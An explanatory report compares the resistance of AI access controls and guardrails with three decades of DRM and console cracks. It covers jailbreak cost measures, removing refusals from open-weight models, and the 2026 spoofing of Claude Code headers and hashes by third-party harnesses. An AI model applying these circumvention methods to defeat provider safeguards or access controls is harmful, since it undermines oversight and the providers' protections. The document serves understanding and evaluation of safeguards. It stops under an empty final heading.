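# How well deployed AI access controls and guardrails resist circumvention by outside developers

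## What is restricted, who gets round it, and how resistance is measured

Companies use access controls and guardrails to limit the use of their AI models. Access controls restrict who may use a system, from where, or through which software. Guardrails limit what a permitted user can get the model to do. Many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, run on machines that the company controls, and customers reach them over the internet. Other companies publish a model as a file that anyone can download. Some people try to get round the limits in both cases. Outside developers are those who try with only the access that any customer or downloader has.

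### The path of a request

A programmer uses a hosted model through a client, a program on her own machine that sends her requests to the company's servers along with a credential that identifies her account. The client may be a plain chat window or a harness, which is software that drives a model through many steps of a task, opening files and running tests between calls to the model. A client-side restriction is one that depends on code or data on the user's machine. For example, the client might hide a feature from customers who have not paid for it. Since the programmer has the client, she can take it apart, alter it, or write another program that sends the same messages.

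Everything after that happens on the provider's machines, so the restrictions there are server-side. The provider first checks that the account is active and paid up, that its plan includes the model, and that the company serves the country the message comes from. Next, an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system, checks the request and blocks it if it classifies it as harmful. If the request passes, the model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to refuse certain things. An output classifier then checks the answer on its way back to the programmer. The company also keeps the exchange in its logs, where slower monitoring can detect patterns that no single message showed.

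In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe such a chain for a hypothetical developer, using the parts they expected leading companies to choose. An output classifier reviews the request and the answer together. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and an identity check makes it hard to return under another name. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past a model's guardrails), adds them to the training data, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

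In real systems, the result of one control can determine how another is applied. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that reads the model's internal activity as it works. The probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. This two-stage design is meant to reduce cost, and adds about 1% to the computing bill, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around the company's Astra model, OpenAI gives accounts it assesses as higher-risk a model that refuses a wider range of requests.

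The programmer faces fewer restrictions if she has the model itself. RUSI (2026), the British defence think tank, distinguishes a model, meaning the trained neural network with its architecture and weights, from a larger system that includes it. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Of the restrictions on the programmer's request, only the trained refusal is in the weights. The account check, both classifiers and the logs are parts of the system, and she need not run any of them.

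She can also remove the model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, and that the original developer cannot patch a weakness in a model it no longer hosts.

### Access controls and guardrails, clients and servers

Anthropic offered one model in two versions at the same time, one protected mainly by guardrails and the other mainly by an access control. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. An outsider who wanted the model's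 hacking capabilities could try to jailbreak Fable 5 or get hold of a partner's account for Mythos 5, and skill at one is not much help with the other.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* makes nearly the same distinction under other names. "Access safeguards" keep a threat actor out of the system entirely, and "system safeguards" stop someone who already has access from eliciting harmful behaviour. AISI adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other two effective over time and matter a great deal for measurement.

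A company can also make its guardrails depend on its access controls. Anthropic states in its plan for guarding against dangerous uses that it lets some users reach models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. For those accounts, the guardrail is only as strong as the control over who can use them, because someone who stole a password to one would not need a jailbreak.

Limits on access and limits on behaviour (guardrails) can each sit on the client or the server. A licence check inside a program on the user's laptop is a client-side access control. A weekly request cap that the provider counts on its own machines is a server-side access control, and editing the laptop program does not change the count. A word filter built into a downloaded app is a client-side guardrail, while the classifiers applied to the programmer's request are server-side guardrails.

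Even a server-side control is unreliable if the provider cannot check who or what it should block. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

### Who tries, and what they want

Most hobbyists and toolmakers want interoperability or a lower price for the same model, not forbidden answers. For instance, they may want to use a subscription they already pay for inside a harness they prefer. The limits in their way are access controls, often client-side ones. Like-minded people have long worked to get round the locks on games and films, which the trade calls digital rights management (DRM). Lawyers call a technical lock on a copyrighted work a technological protection measure, and Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium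 Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing one.

Rival laboratories want large numbers of answers so that they can train their own models on them. This practice, called distillation, can pass on some of a competitor's ability at a fraction of the original cost. A laboratory that does this against the provider's terms needs many accounts and a lot of ordinary-looking traffic, so the account check and the later monitoring are bigger obstacles to it than the trained refusals.

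Security researchers often attack a system with its owner's consent, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme through which researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers want to show that a weakness exists, so a single convincing demonstration may be enough. Criminals need a method that works repeatedly and on the task at hand. They range from gangs with money and staff to the "novice" adversary assumed by Clymer and colleagues, who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A restriction that stops the novice may barely slow the gang, so a figure for resistance means little without a description of the attacker.

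### Five measures of resistance

People usually ask whether a restriction has been broken, which is a poor measure of resistance because the answer is so often yes, for weak and strong restrictions alike. By late 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. One of those systems took ten minutes of expert time to break with a publicly known technique, while another took more than seven hours.

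A "no" to the question of whether a model's safeguards can be broken is not much more informative than a "yes". FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The group warns that this result does not certify the two models as secure. They resisted the attacks it ran, but it had deliberately held some back. Five measures together capture most of the information that a yes-or-no answer leaves out.

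Time to first break is how long it takes for someone to first get past a restriction, measured either in calendar time from release or in hours of expert work. The two can differ widely because calendar time also depends on how many people try. A weak restriction on a product nobody wants may last for years, while one on a popular product may fail in its first weekend because thousands of people worked on it. Hours of expert work are therefore the fairer measure of the restriction's strength, while calendar time measures how long the owner is protected in practice.

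The skill and money needed to get past guardrails are hard to measure. FAR.AI calculated that an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for the weakest model, and estimated a minimum of more than $14,000 for the two strongest. These are search costs for a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says a skilled one could likely find far more ways around the guardrails. Clymer and colleagues measure time instead. Each member of a red team works through a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against hours spent. The developer simulates account bans by telling the attacker when one would have occurred and adding hours to the time spent. A second team determines how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity check.

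The curve is used to compare the time it takes to get round the safeguards with the time the model's help would save. If getting round them generally takes longer, the attacker has no reason to bother, even though the safeguards are breakable. Where the answer is less obvious, Clymer and colleagues combine the curve with estimates of how the hours a novice puts in affect the chance of success, and of how many hours novices are willing to put in. The second estimate comes largely from expert judgement and is the least certain part of the method.

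Breadth is how much an attack unlocks. It may unlock one answer or a whole field of them, one account or every account. The term "universal" has no agreed meaning. FAR.AI applies it to an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues reserve it for a routine that turns any question into one that the guarded model answers as an unrestricted model would. A company that reports "no universal jailbreak" under this stricter definition could still have several under FAR.AI's.

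Resistance also depends on how easily a break spreads. The first person to get through may need rare skill, but the later risk depends on how much skill and effort everyone else needs. An altered program is a file that people who could never have made it can download and run. A jailbreak may be a paragraph that anyone can paste, or it may take skill and many retries each time. In a follow-up post, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity, with separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. On the first score, a method already in public circulation gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

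The last measure is how long a break works before it is repaired. On a hosted model, a technique that spreads widely tends to be repaired sooner, because the provider can read the forums where people share it and heavy use leaves more traces in the logs. Spread has no such effect with downloaded weights, because the developer can't reach the copies. Anthropic's draft scale doesn't score repair time separately, although it lists the lack of a near-term repair as one reason to raise a rating. This seems to give repair time too little weight, as two hypothetical cases show.

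Suppose Company A and Company B each sell a model by subscription, and each allows only its own client to connect. A enforces the rule on its servers. Outsiders get past it on the first day, and A fixes the flaw within an hour. B enforces the rule in the client program, which holds for 30 days until someone publishes an altered copy, and B never fixes it. B's restriction takes about a month longer to break, but over the first year it is open for 335 days, while A's is open for at most an hour.

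Outsiders who have beaten A's restriction once will probably do it again. If they found a new hole every day and A took an hour to close each one, they could get round the restriction for 365 hours a year, or about 4% of the time, compared with 92% for B's. They would have to find about 22 new holes a day to match B's figure. Most users would give up long before that, because a tool that stops working every day is hardly worth installing.

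All of this assumes that the loss grows with the hours of unauthorised use, which is roughly true of a subscription but false of anything an outsider needs to take only once. If the two companies had been guarding an unreleased film, one hour of unauthorised access would have been enough for a copy to get out, so A's quick repair would have come too late and B's 30 days would have protected the film better.

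## Locks on software and media that run on the user's own machine

A film studio that sells a DVD wants the buyer to watch the film but not copy it. So it encrypts the film on the disc, and the makers of DVD players build in a key that decrypts it. Encryption normally stops a third person from reading a message that two others exchange. With a DVD, the buyer is both the intended viewer and the person who might copy the film, and she has the disc, the player and the key stored inside the player.

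Protected games, consoles and locked phones enforce their restrictions on a machine the buyer owns. They provide about thirty years of evidence on how long such client-side restrictions last, far more than AI products do.

### How a lock comes off

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product operates without its designer's plans. It begins with inspection. A program has to reach the user's machine in a form the processor can run, and a person with the right tools can read anything in that form, though it may take months. She can translate the machine instructions into readable code, or pause the program while it runs and look at what is in memory.

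Someone trying to break a lock on software or media looks for a check or a key. A check is a point where the program tests a condition, such as whether the licence is valid, and continues or stops depending on the result. A key is a number needed to unscramble the film or game. The designer can hide the key well while the program is idle, but a program that plays a film on an ordinary computer has to use the key on that computer, if only for a moment.

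A user who finds a key can write her own player that ignores the studio's rules. If she finds a check, she can alter the program so that it always passes, or leave the program unchanged and give it false information about the machine it runs on. She then shares the result with people who lack her skill.

The DVD lock, called the Content Scramble System (CSS), came into use around 1996. Its keys were only 40 bits long, which was short even then. In October 1999 three programmers, two of whom are still anonymous, released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted the discs. Until then, people could not play encrypted DVDs on free operating systems such as Linux.

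The film industry used much stronger encryption for the next generation of discs. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects HD DVD and Blu-ray, uses 128-bit keys, which are too long to guess. But less than nine months after HD DVD launched, a programmer known as muslix64 got around AACS without breaking the cipher, by taking keys from a player program while it was playing a disc.

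AACS also let the industry revoke a leaked key, so that discs pressed afterwards would no longer open with it. The industry revoked one in the spring of 2007, but outsiders published a working replacement in May, the same month the first discs with the renewed protection went on sale.

### From release to first break

The table below shows the time from the first retail sale to the first public break. It lists both a partial and a complete break where the partial one came well before the complete one.

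| Lock | First sold | Public break | Time held | Could the owner repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years | No |
| HD DVD (AACS) | March 2006 | December 2006 | Under 9 months | Partly, on new discs |
| Blu-ray (AACS) | June 2006 | January 2007 | About 7 months | Partly, on new discs |
| First iPhone | 29 June 2007 | 3 July 2007 (activation); August 2007 (carrier lock) | 4 days; about 2 months | Yes, by software update, until the next break |
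| Original Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | About 6 months | Only in newly made consoles |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (partial); January 2011 (signing keys) | About 3 years; about 4 years | Partly, by software update |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2024 (partial); March 2026 (hardware) | Over 10 years; over 12 years | Yes in 2024; no in 2026 |
| Apple's iMessage | 2011 | 5 December 2023 (Beeper Mini) | Not comparable | Yes, within 3 days |

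The iMessage row has no holding time because Beeper Mini, an Android app described below, was not the first unofficial way to access Apple's messaging service. The row is included for the information in its last column.

Outsiders broke part of the iPhone's lock faster than any of the others. Jon Lech Johansen, the only known developer of DeCSS, took four days to activate a phone without the AT&T contract that Apple required. Outsiders could not make calls on another carrier until August. The phone was one of the most wanted gadgets in the world that summer, so many people were trying to unlock it.

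Microsoft hid the secret start-up code for its first Xbox inside a custom chip and put a decoy in the ordinary memory where an attacker would look first. But the chip sent the real code to the processor unencrypted, over connections on the circuit board, and a graduate student at MIT read it there with simple hardware he had built himself.

Outsiders broke the protections on Sony's PlayStation 3 through a series of attacks, each of which used what the last had revealed, according to Design & Reuse, a site for the chip industry. An early attack physically interfered with the memory connections to gain control of the operating system. By the end, outsiders had the root code-signing keys, which Sony used to mark software as genuine, and could install any software they liked.

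### Why the Xbox One lasted twelve years

Chen (2019), one of the Microsoft engineers who secured the Xbox One, claimed in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console since the first Atari to play pirated games. Chen said nobody had yet done this to the Xbox One, which had been on sale for nearly six years.

Microsoft assumed that the owner was the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a firmware company's account of Chen's talk, the designers trusted only the main processor chip, whose features are too small to alter economically. They treated everything else as hostile, including the hard drive, the memory and every pin on the chip, because an owner could replace any of it with a device that imitated the original.

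Microsoft tried to make modifying a console too expensive to be worthwhile, not impossible. 3mdeb reports that the company wanted a modification to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Clymer and colleagues make the same comparison of cost and gain for jailbreaks.

The Xbox One makes each key available only during the stage of start-up that needs it. A separate security processor stops the owner from going back to an older version of the system with a known hole. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the conference talk that announced the break, explains that Microsoft signed and protected each layer above the security processor separately, under keys that change over time. Someone who broke one version of the software could not use that to decrypt the next.

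In 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an exploit that tested this design. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave users full control of the part of the system that runs apps. It did not let them play pirated games. Microsoft fixed the hole and removed from its store the app that the exploit relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). Owners who had installed the update were no longer vulnerable.

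The boot ROM, the first code the console runs, is part of the chip itself and was the one thing Microsoft could not update. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack on it that gives control of every layer above and that no software update can fix. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

Even so, few owners are likely to use the attack. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that it works only on the 2013 model, needs several hardware modifications and is very hard to carry out. That could change if someone builds the method into a chip that owners can install, and TechSpot mentions speculation about such a chip. But newer consoles have already largely replaced the Xbox One, so the lock protected its games for most of the period in which Microsoft had many to sell.

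The console may have held out for twelve years partly because few skilled people were trying to break it. Microsoft lets owners switch it into a developer mode and run their own apps, in the same part of the system that the 2024 exploit opened up. That gave hobbyists much of what they usually break consoles to get. Nobody has published how many hours experts spent attacking the console, so it is unclear how much of its resistance came from good engineering and how much from a lack of attempts.

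### A lock with a server behind it

Beeper Mini shows how different the outcome of circumvention is when the owner of the restriction also runs the service behind it. Beeper, a messaging start-up, launched the app on 5 December 2023. It let Android users send and receive messages through iMessage, which Apple offers only on its own devices. A high-school student had worked out how Apple's client identifies itself to Apple's servers, and Beeper's app identified itself in the same way.

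Beeper's reverse engineering was a complete success, but three days later the messages stopped. Apple said it had blocked techniques that used fake credentials to gain access. Beeper restored a reduced service within days, and Apple interfered with it again. Before Christmas, Beeper announced one last workaround, which required users to have a Mac or an old iPhone, and said it would not keep trying to get around Apple's blocks.

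Every message passed through Apple's servers, so Apple could change what they accepted at any time, without having to hide anything more carefully. After each change, Beeper had to find a new way in and explain the outage to its customers.

How much power a server connection gives the owner depends on what the server supplies. An iMessage user needs Apple to deliver each message. A single-player game, however, may contact a server only to check whether it is allowed to start, when everything the player wants is already on her disk. If someone removes that check or fakes the server's reply, she can play without the server's approval.

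### Denuvo and the value of a few weeks

Denuvo is a protection system for PC games, introduced in 2014 and owned by the security company Irdeto. It combines scrambled code with the kind of online permission just described. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, Denuvo ties a game to the hardware it runs on, limits the number of activations and contacts a server periodically. It also runs parts of the game inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own workings, which makes those parts much harder to read.

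Denuvo's effectiveness has risen and fallen. According to Tom's Hardware, the first version lasted about a month and a later one about a year and a half. In 2017 pirates were again releasing games on launch day. Denuvo added another layer of scrambling around 2018, which brought the delay back to weeks or months until crackers caught up in 2019. It did best between 2020 and 2025, when apparently only two people were actively cracking it and most protected games stayed uncracked.

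Nobody fully removed Denuvo from a game released in 2025 until the spring of 2026, when a cracker known as voices38 removed it from *Doom: The Dark Ages*, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*.

By then, another method had made it less important to remove Denuvo completely. In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a demonstration of a bypass that left the game almost unmodified. Its software runs underneath Windows and returns false results to Denuvo's checks, so the protection appears to work normally. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that these bypasses are much easier to develop than a traditional crack, and that they cut pirates' wait from weeks to hours. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem*, one of the biggest releases of early 2026, lasted one hour,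 according to Tom's Hardware.

Early versions of the bypass required users to turn off major Windows security features and give software from anonymous developers complete control of the computer. FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, refused to carry these releases until the developers removed some of the worst requirements.

Full removal has become quicker too. voices38 removed Denuvo from *Requiem* in under 40 days and claims that the work takes about two weeks with purpose-built tools, according to *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* (Ganesan, 2026). eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports that the protection on *Phantom Blade Zero* lasted less than a month. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reports that, by one count, every known Denuvo game on PC had been cracked or bypassed, except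 for a small group of virtual-reality titles.

Irdeto promised updated protection and, on 14 September 2026, sued voices38, whose real name it does not know, over 26 games under the DMCA's ban on circumvention. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) quotes voices38's response that "Everything will continue as normal." But TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that the group behind the bypasses disbanded within two weeks, after a member cited legal action as a concern. Because so few people have the skill to break this kind of lock, scaring off one group can protect it more than an update does.

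William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what Denuvo's protection is worth to publishers in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, which *Entertainment Computing* put online in 2024. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Steam does not publish sales, so he used the number of user reviews and players as stand-ins.

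Some games lost their protection in days and others kept it for months. Volckmann treated this timing as largely random, as he explains in a passage quoted by TweakTown. If it is, he can compare how sales hold up in games with and without a crack and attribute the difference to piracy. The timing is probably not completely random, since crackers may target the most popular games first, which could distort the estimate.

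A crack in the first week after a PC game's release cost about 20% of revenue, and one after six weeks cost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Slashdot gives an average loss of 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. After twelve weeks a game earns so little that a crack barely affects revenue, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection at minimal loss.

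Suppose a game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. On Slashdot's figures, a crack in the first week costs the publisher $10 million and one after six weeks costs $2.5 million. A lock that everybody knows will fail is therefore worth up to $7.5 million if it fails in the seventh week instead of the first. The publisher has to subtract Denuvo's fees from this, along with any sales lost to players who refuse to buy games with Denuvo. The study cannot show how many players refuse, because every game in the sample had Denuvo.

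*Requiem* is a weak counterexample. It sold five million copies in five days even though the bypass was available within hours of release, but nobody knows what it would have sold otherwise, and the total includes console copies, which the bypass did not affect. Many would-be pirates may also have been unwilling to switch off their computer's defences for a game. Volckmann's data end three years before the bypass appeared, so his 20% figure describes ordinary cracks. An awkward, risky crack on launch day might cost a publisher less.

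### Has AI made reverse engineering cheap?

In its most effective years, Denuvo depended on a shortage of people able and willing to crack it. Tom's Hardware attributes the difficulty of cracking it to how rarely people, especially unpaid ones, combine the necessary skill, persistence and free time. If an AI model could do the tedious work of reading the code, that shortage would end.

AISI reported on 30 April 2026 that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a reverse-engineering puzzle. To decode a program, the model had to build a disassembler, a tool that turns the numbers a machine executes back into readable instructions. GPT-5.5 solved the puzzle without human help in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73, according to Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 12 hours, Digital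 Today reports.

That makes the model roughly 70 times faster than the expert. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the expert's work would cost $1,200, nearly 700 times as much as the model's.

The puzzle was one of 95 that AISI uses to test models' hacking skills, and a particularly hard one that GPT-5.5 happened to solve. Across the hardest group of tasks, the model succeeded 71.4% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had both substantially outpaced its earlier trends for progress in hacking skills, but was unsure whether a faster trend had begun. The April figures are better read as a minimum for what models can do.

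A commercial lock differs from such a puzzle in several ways. The puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must recover a hidden piece of text. The designer makes sure an answer exists, and the solver knows at once when she has found it. A cracker who removes a check from a game gets no such confirmation. Another check that she missed may fail ten hours into the story, or only on a certain make of processor, and she has to find it by testing. *Requiem* is also a 74-gigabyte download, and voices38 called it their hardest job so far, although its protection had only two new features.

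The test is also weak evidence about the other defences described above. A model that reads code well still cannot read a key that never leaves a chip, and Gaasedelen had to build his own measuring equipment to study the Xbox One. Faster reverse engineering could have shortened Beeper's outages on iMessage, but Apple would still have decided which messages to deliver. Models should save the most effort where the only obstacle is code on the user's own disk, as is roughly the case for Denuvo and many locks in AI client programs.

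Published accounts give little evidence that AI contributed to Denuvo's collapse, though it came just as models were becoming good at this work. Tom's Hardware traces the bypass to MKDev's use of public documentation, and TorrentFreak credits a method that avoids most of the reverse engineering. Neither mentions AI. voices38 attributes the faster cracks to their own toolkits, which a model may or may not have helped write.

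If AI had already made removing Denuvo much easier, more people should be doing it. Yet in 2026 Maruccia described voices38 as reportedly the only known developer removing Denuvo completely from new games. The bypass may partly explain this, because few people will spend two weeks on a clean crack when a rougher one is available on the first day. A better sign of change would be a newcomer stripping a current version of Denuvo with a model's help, but no such case is publicly known.

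## Checks in AI client programs and in models shipped to devices

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding harness for its Claude models. Anthropic wants customers on a flat monthly subscription to use it rather than a rival program. To enforce this, Anthropic's servers have to identify which program sent each request.

A server cannot identify the program that sent a request, because it receives only a string of bytes, and any program on the customer's machine can send the same bytes. The customer's login doesn't identify the program either, because she uses the same account whichever program she runs. A password works because its owner wants to keep it from other people, but the secret that would identify Claude Code is on the computer of the customer it is meant to stop, and she may be glad to pass it to another program.

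Three kinds of check need no special hardware. A header check reads the labels that a client attaches to each request, such as its name and version, but another program can attach the same labels. A prompt check looks for text that identifies the harness. Harnesses send the model long instructions before the user's first question, and a rival's instructions often contain the rival's name until the rival rewrites them. The third check uses a hash, a short code that the client calculates from each request using a method its maker keeps secret. Outsiders can't reuse an old hash on a new request, so they have to work out the method. That takes more work, but the method is in the program on their computer, just as the key for DVDs was in the player.

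### The price gap

Anthropic sells subscriptions to its models for $20 to $200 a month, with usage limits. It also sells the same models through the Claude API, the interface meant for other companies' programs, which charges by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. VentureBeat quotes a user who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily consume more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, five times the price of a $200 subscription. A developer's history of the dispute, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, gives a range of $1,000 to $5,800 for agents in outside harnesses but cites no source. Both figures use retail prices, so they don't show what the work cost Anthropic.

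A flat price below the API rate can be profitable if most subscribers stay well under their limits. People who type their own requests usually do, because they stop to read the answers and to sleep. But OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, can keep agents running around the clock, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains. Customers who used their subscription logins in OpenClaw, or in the open-source coding harness OpenCode, could get continuous work at a price set for occasional use.

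Outside harnesses could also cost Anthropic more per task. A harness typically resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. With prompt caching, the server reuses its stored work on the unchanged part and fully processes only the new text. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The harness sends 2.55 million tokens in total, of which only 100,000 are new. If it arranges the text in a way that prevents any reuse, the server has to process about 25 times as many tokens from scratch. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said outside services were hard to sustain because they bypassed the caching, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026).

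### Five months of blocks and workarounds

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began rejecting subscription logins from outside harnesses. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) collected complaints that day from users of OpenCode and of Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw. OpenCode had gained access by attaching Claude Code's headers to its requests. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against this kind of imitation. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to reverse the bans.

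At some point Anthropic may have started rejecting system prompts that contained the name of its rival OpenCode. In *Anthropic Blocks "OpenCode" Term in Claude Code OAuth System Prompts*, ryanvogel offered a script and a video as proof that the servers did so. This is one developer's claim, and such a check would be easy to get past.

OpenCode's makers responded to the January block by launching a $200-a-month plan, which reportedly used Anthropic's commercial API. They also arranged with OpenAI for customers to use their OpenAI subscriptions inside OpenCode. The block brought the project a lot of publicity. According to AI Central's *Escape Velocity*, it gained 18,000 stars in two weeks on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

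The block does not seem to have kept OpenCode out for long. Ten weeks later, the program still included a plugin for logging in with a Claude subscription and the imitated headers. The project removed both on 19 March, after Anthropic sent a legal request. According to Bob (2026), in *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode*, a post on the blog of the competing harness gptme, other developers published copies of OpenCode with the change reversed within hours. At least three plugins that restored the login appeared within a day. Anthropic could write to OpenCode because it knew who ran the project, but it would have had to pursue the maker of every copy and plugin separately.

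Anthropic then accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a release on 30 March included a file that let anyone turn the program's scrambled code back into readable form. This exposed more than 512,000 lines, and outsiders had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic took the release down. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that this was the company's second accidental disclosure within days.

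Outsiders found evidence of a hidden hash in the leaked code. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a post by a rival toolmaker, describes a system of client attestation, which lets a client prove to a server that it is the genuine program. Claude Code calculated the hash in a layer beneath its main code, so a programmer who studied only the main code would not see the calculation. After the leak revealed the check, outsiders knew what to look for.

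Anthropic released new versions often and could change the check in each one. Even so, around 21 May an outside project published an update, *feat(cch): add seeds for Claude Code up to 2.1.144* (2026), that let it keep reproducing the hash. This was more than seven weeks and 56 version numbers after the leaked release, 2.1.88, and outsiders had by then automated the work of keeping up with new versions.

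Apple did much better against Beeper, whose customers noticed every outage. By contrast, a programmer already experimenting with harnesses can tolerate a broken login for an afternoon and install the next fix herself.

### Anthropic's reasons and the developers' complaints

On 3 April, Cherny announced that subscriptions would stop covering outside harnesses the next day. Customers could still use Claude in them, but would have to pay by the token, through the API or "extra usage" added to a subscription. He said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools used them, and that it was giving priority to customers of its own products and API because capacity was limited.

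Shihipar had given a different reason in January, saying that outside harnesses introduced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users often blamed the model when something failed. Cherny also denied that the company was hostile to open source. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) reports that he described the problem as one of "engineering constraints" and had contributed changes to improve OpenClaw's caching. Anthropic offered full refunds to subscribers unhappy with the change.

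The developers complained mainly that they already paid for Claude and should be able to choose the program they used it in. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Others objected that Anthropic gave no warning, so automated work stopped overnight. The company added an explicit ban to its terms of service on 19 February, nearly six weeks after it began enforcing one.

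Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out the open-source original. He said he tried to talk the company out of the April change but only delayed it by a week.

Anthropic and the developers both left something out of their arguments. Inefficient caching does raise costs, but Cherny's contributions to OpenClaw suggest that harness makers could have fixed much of it, so it supports charging by use better than it supports a ban. Limited capacity is also a reason to restrain anyone who runs agents all night, including in Claude Code. The developers still had access to the models and lost only a discount that Anthropic had not meant to offer them. By then, Steinberger had also taken a job at OpenAI, which was competing for the same customers.

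### From blocking to billing

After the April change, customers could still run OpenClaw on a subscription by having it operate the real Claude Code through the command "claude -p", which runs the program without a person at the keyboard. On 13 May, Anthropic announced a plan that would have ended this and allowed outside harnesses again on different terms. From 15 June, each subscriber would get a separate monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 to $200 depending on their subscription tier. Anthropic would charge that use at API prices, and unspent credit would expire at the end of the month.

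Anthropic presented the credit as an addition to the subscription, but many developers saw it as a cut. Theo Browne, whose team makes the program T3 Code, said it would reduce what his users got from a subscription by a factor of 25. Zed, which makes a code editor, called it "a major cost increase" for heavy users. OpenAI responded by offering new business customers two months of free use of its coding tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

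Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that the company feared losing customers to a cheaper rival shortly before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic said only that it wanted the plan to fit the way people use Claude. Its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), confirms that use of "claude -p", third-party apps and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, still counts toward the ordinary subscription limits.

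Even so, some outside harnesses did not get the subscription price. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes logging in to Pi, another open-source harness, with a Claude account in July. The login worked, but Anthropic billed the usage by the token, probably because the June notice covers apps that run Anthropic's own software, while Pi contacts the servers directly. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* similarly allows customers to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even inside another company's product, but does not allow other developers to offer a Claude login in their own apps.

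### What ended the contest

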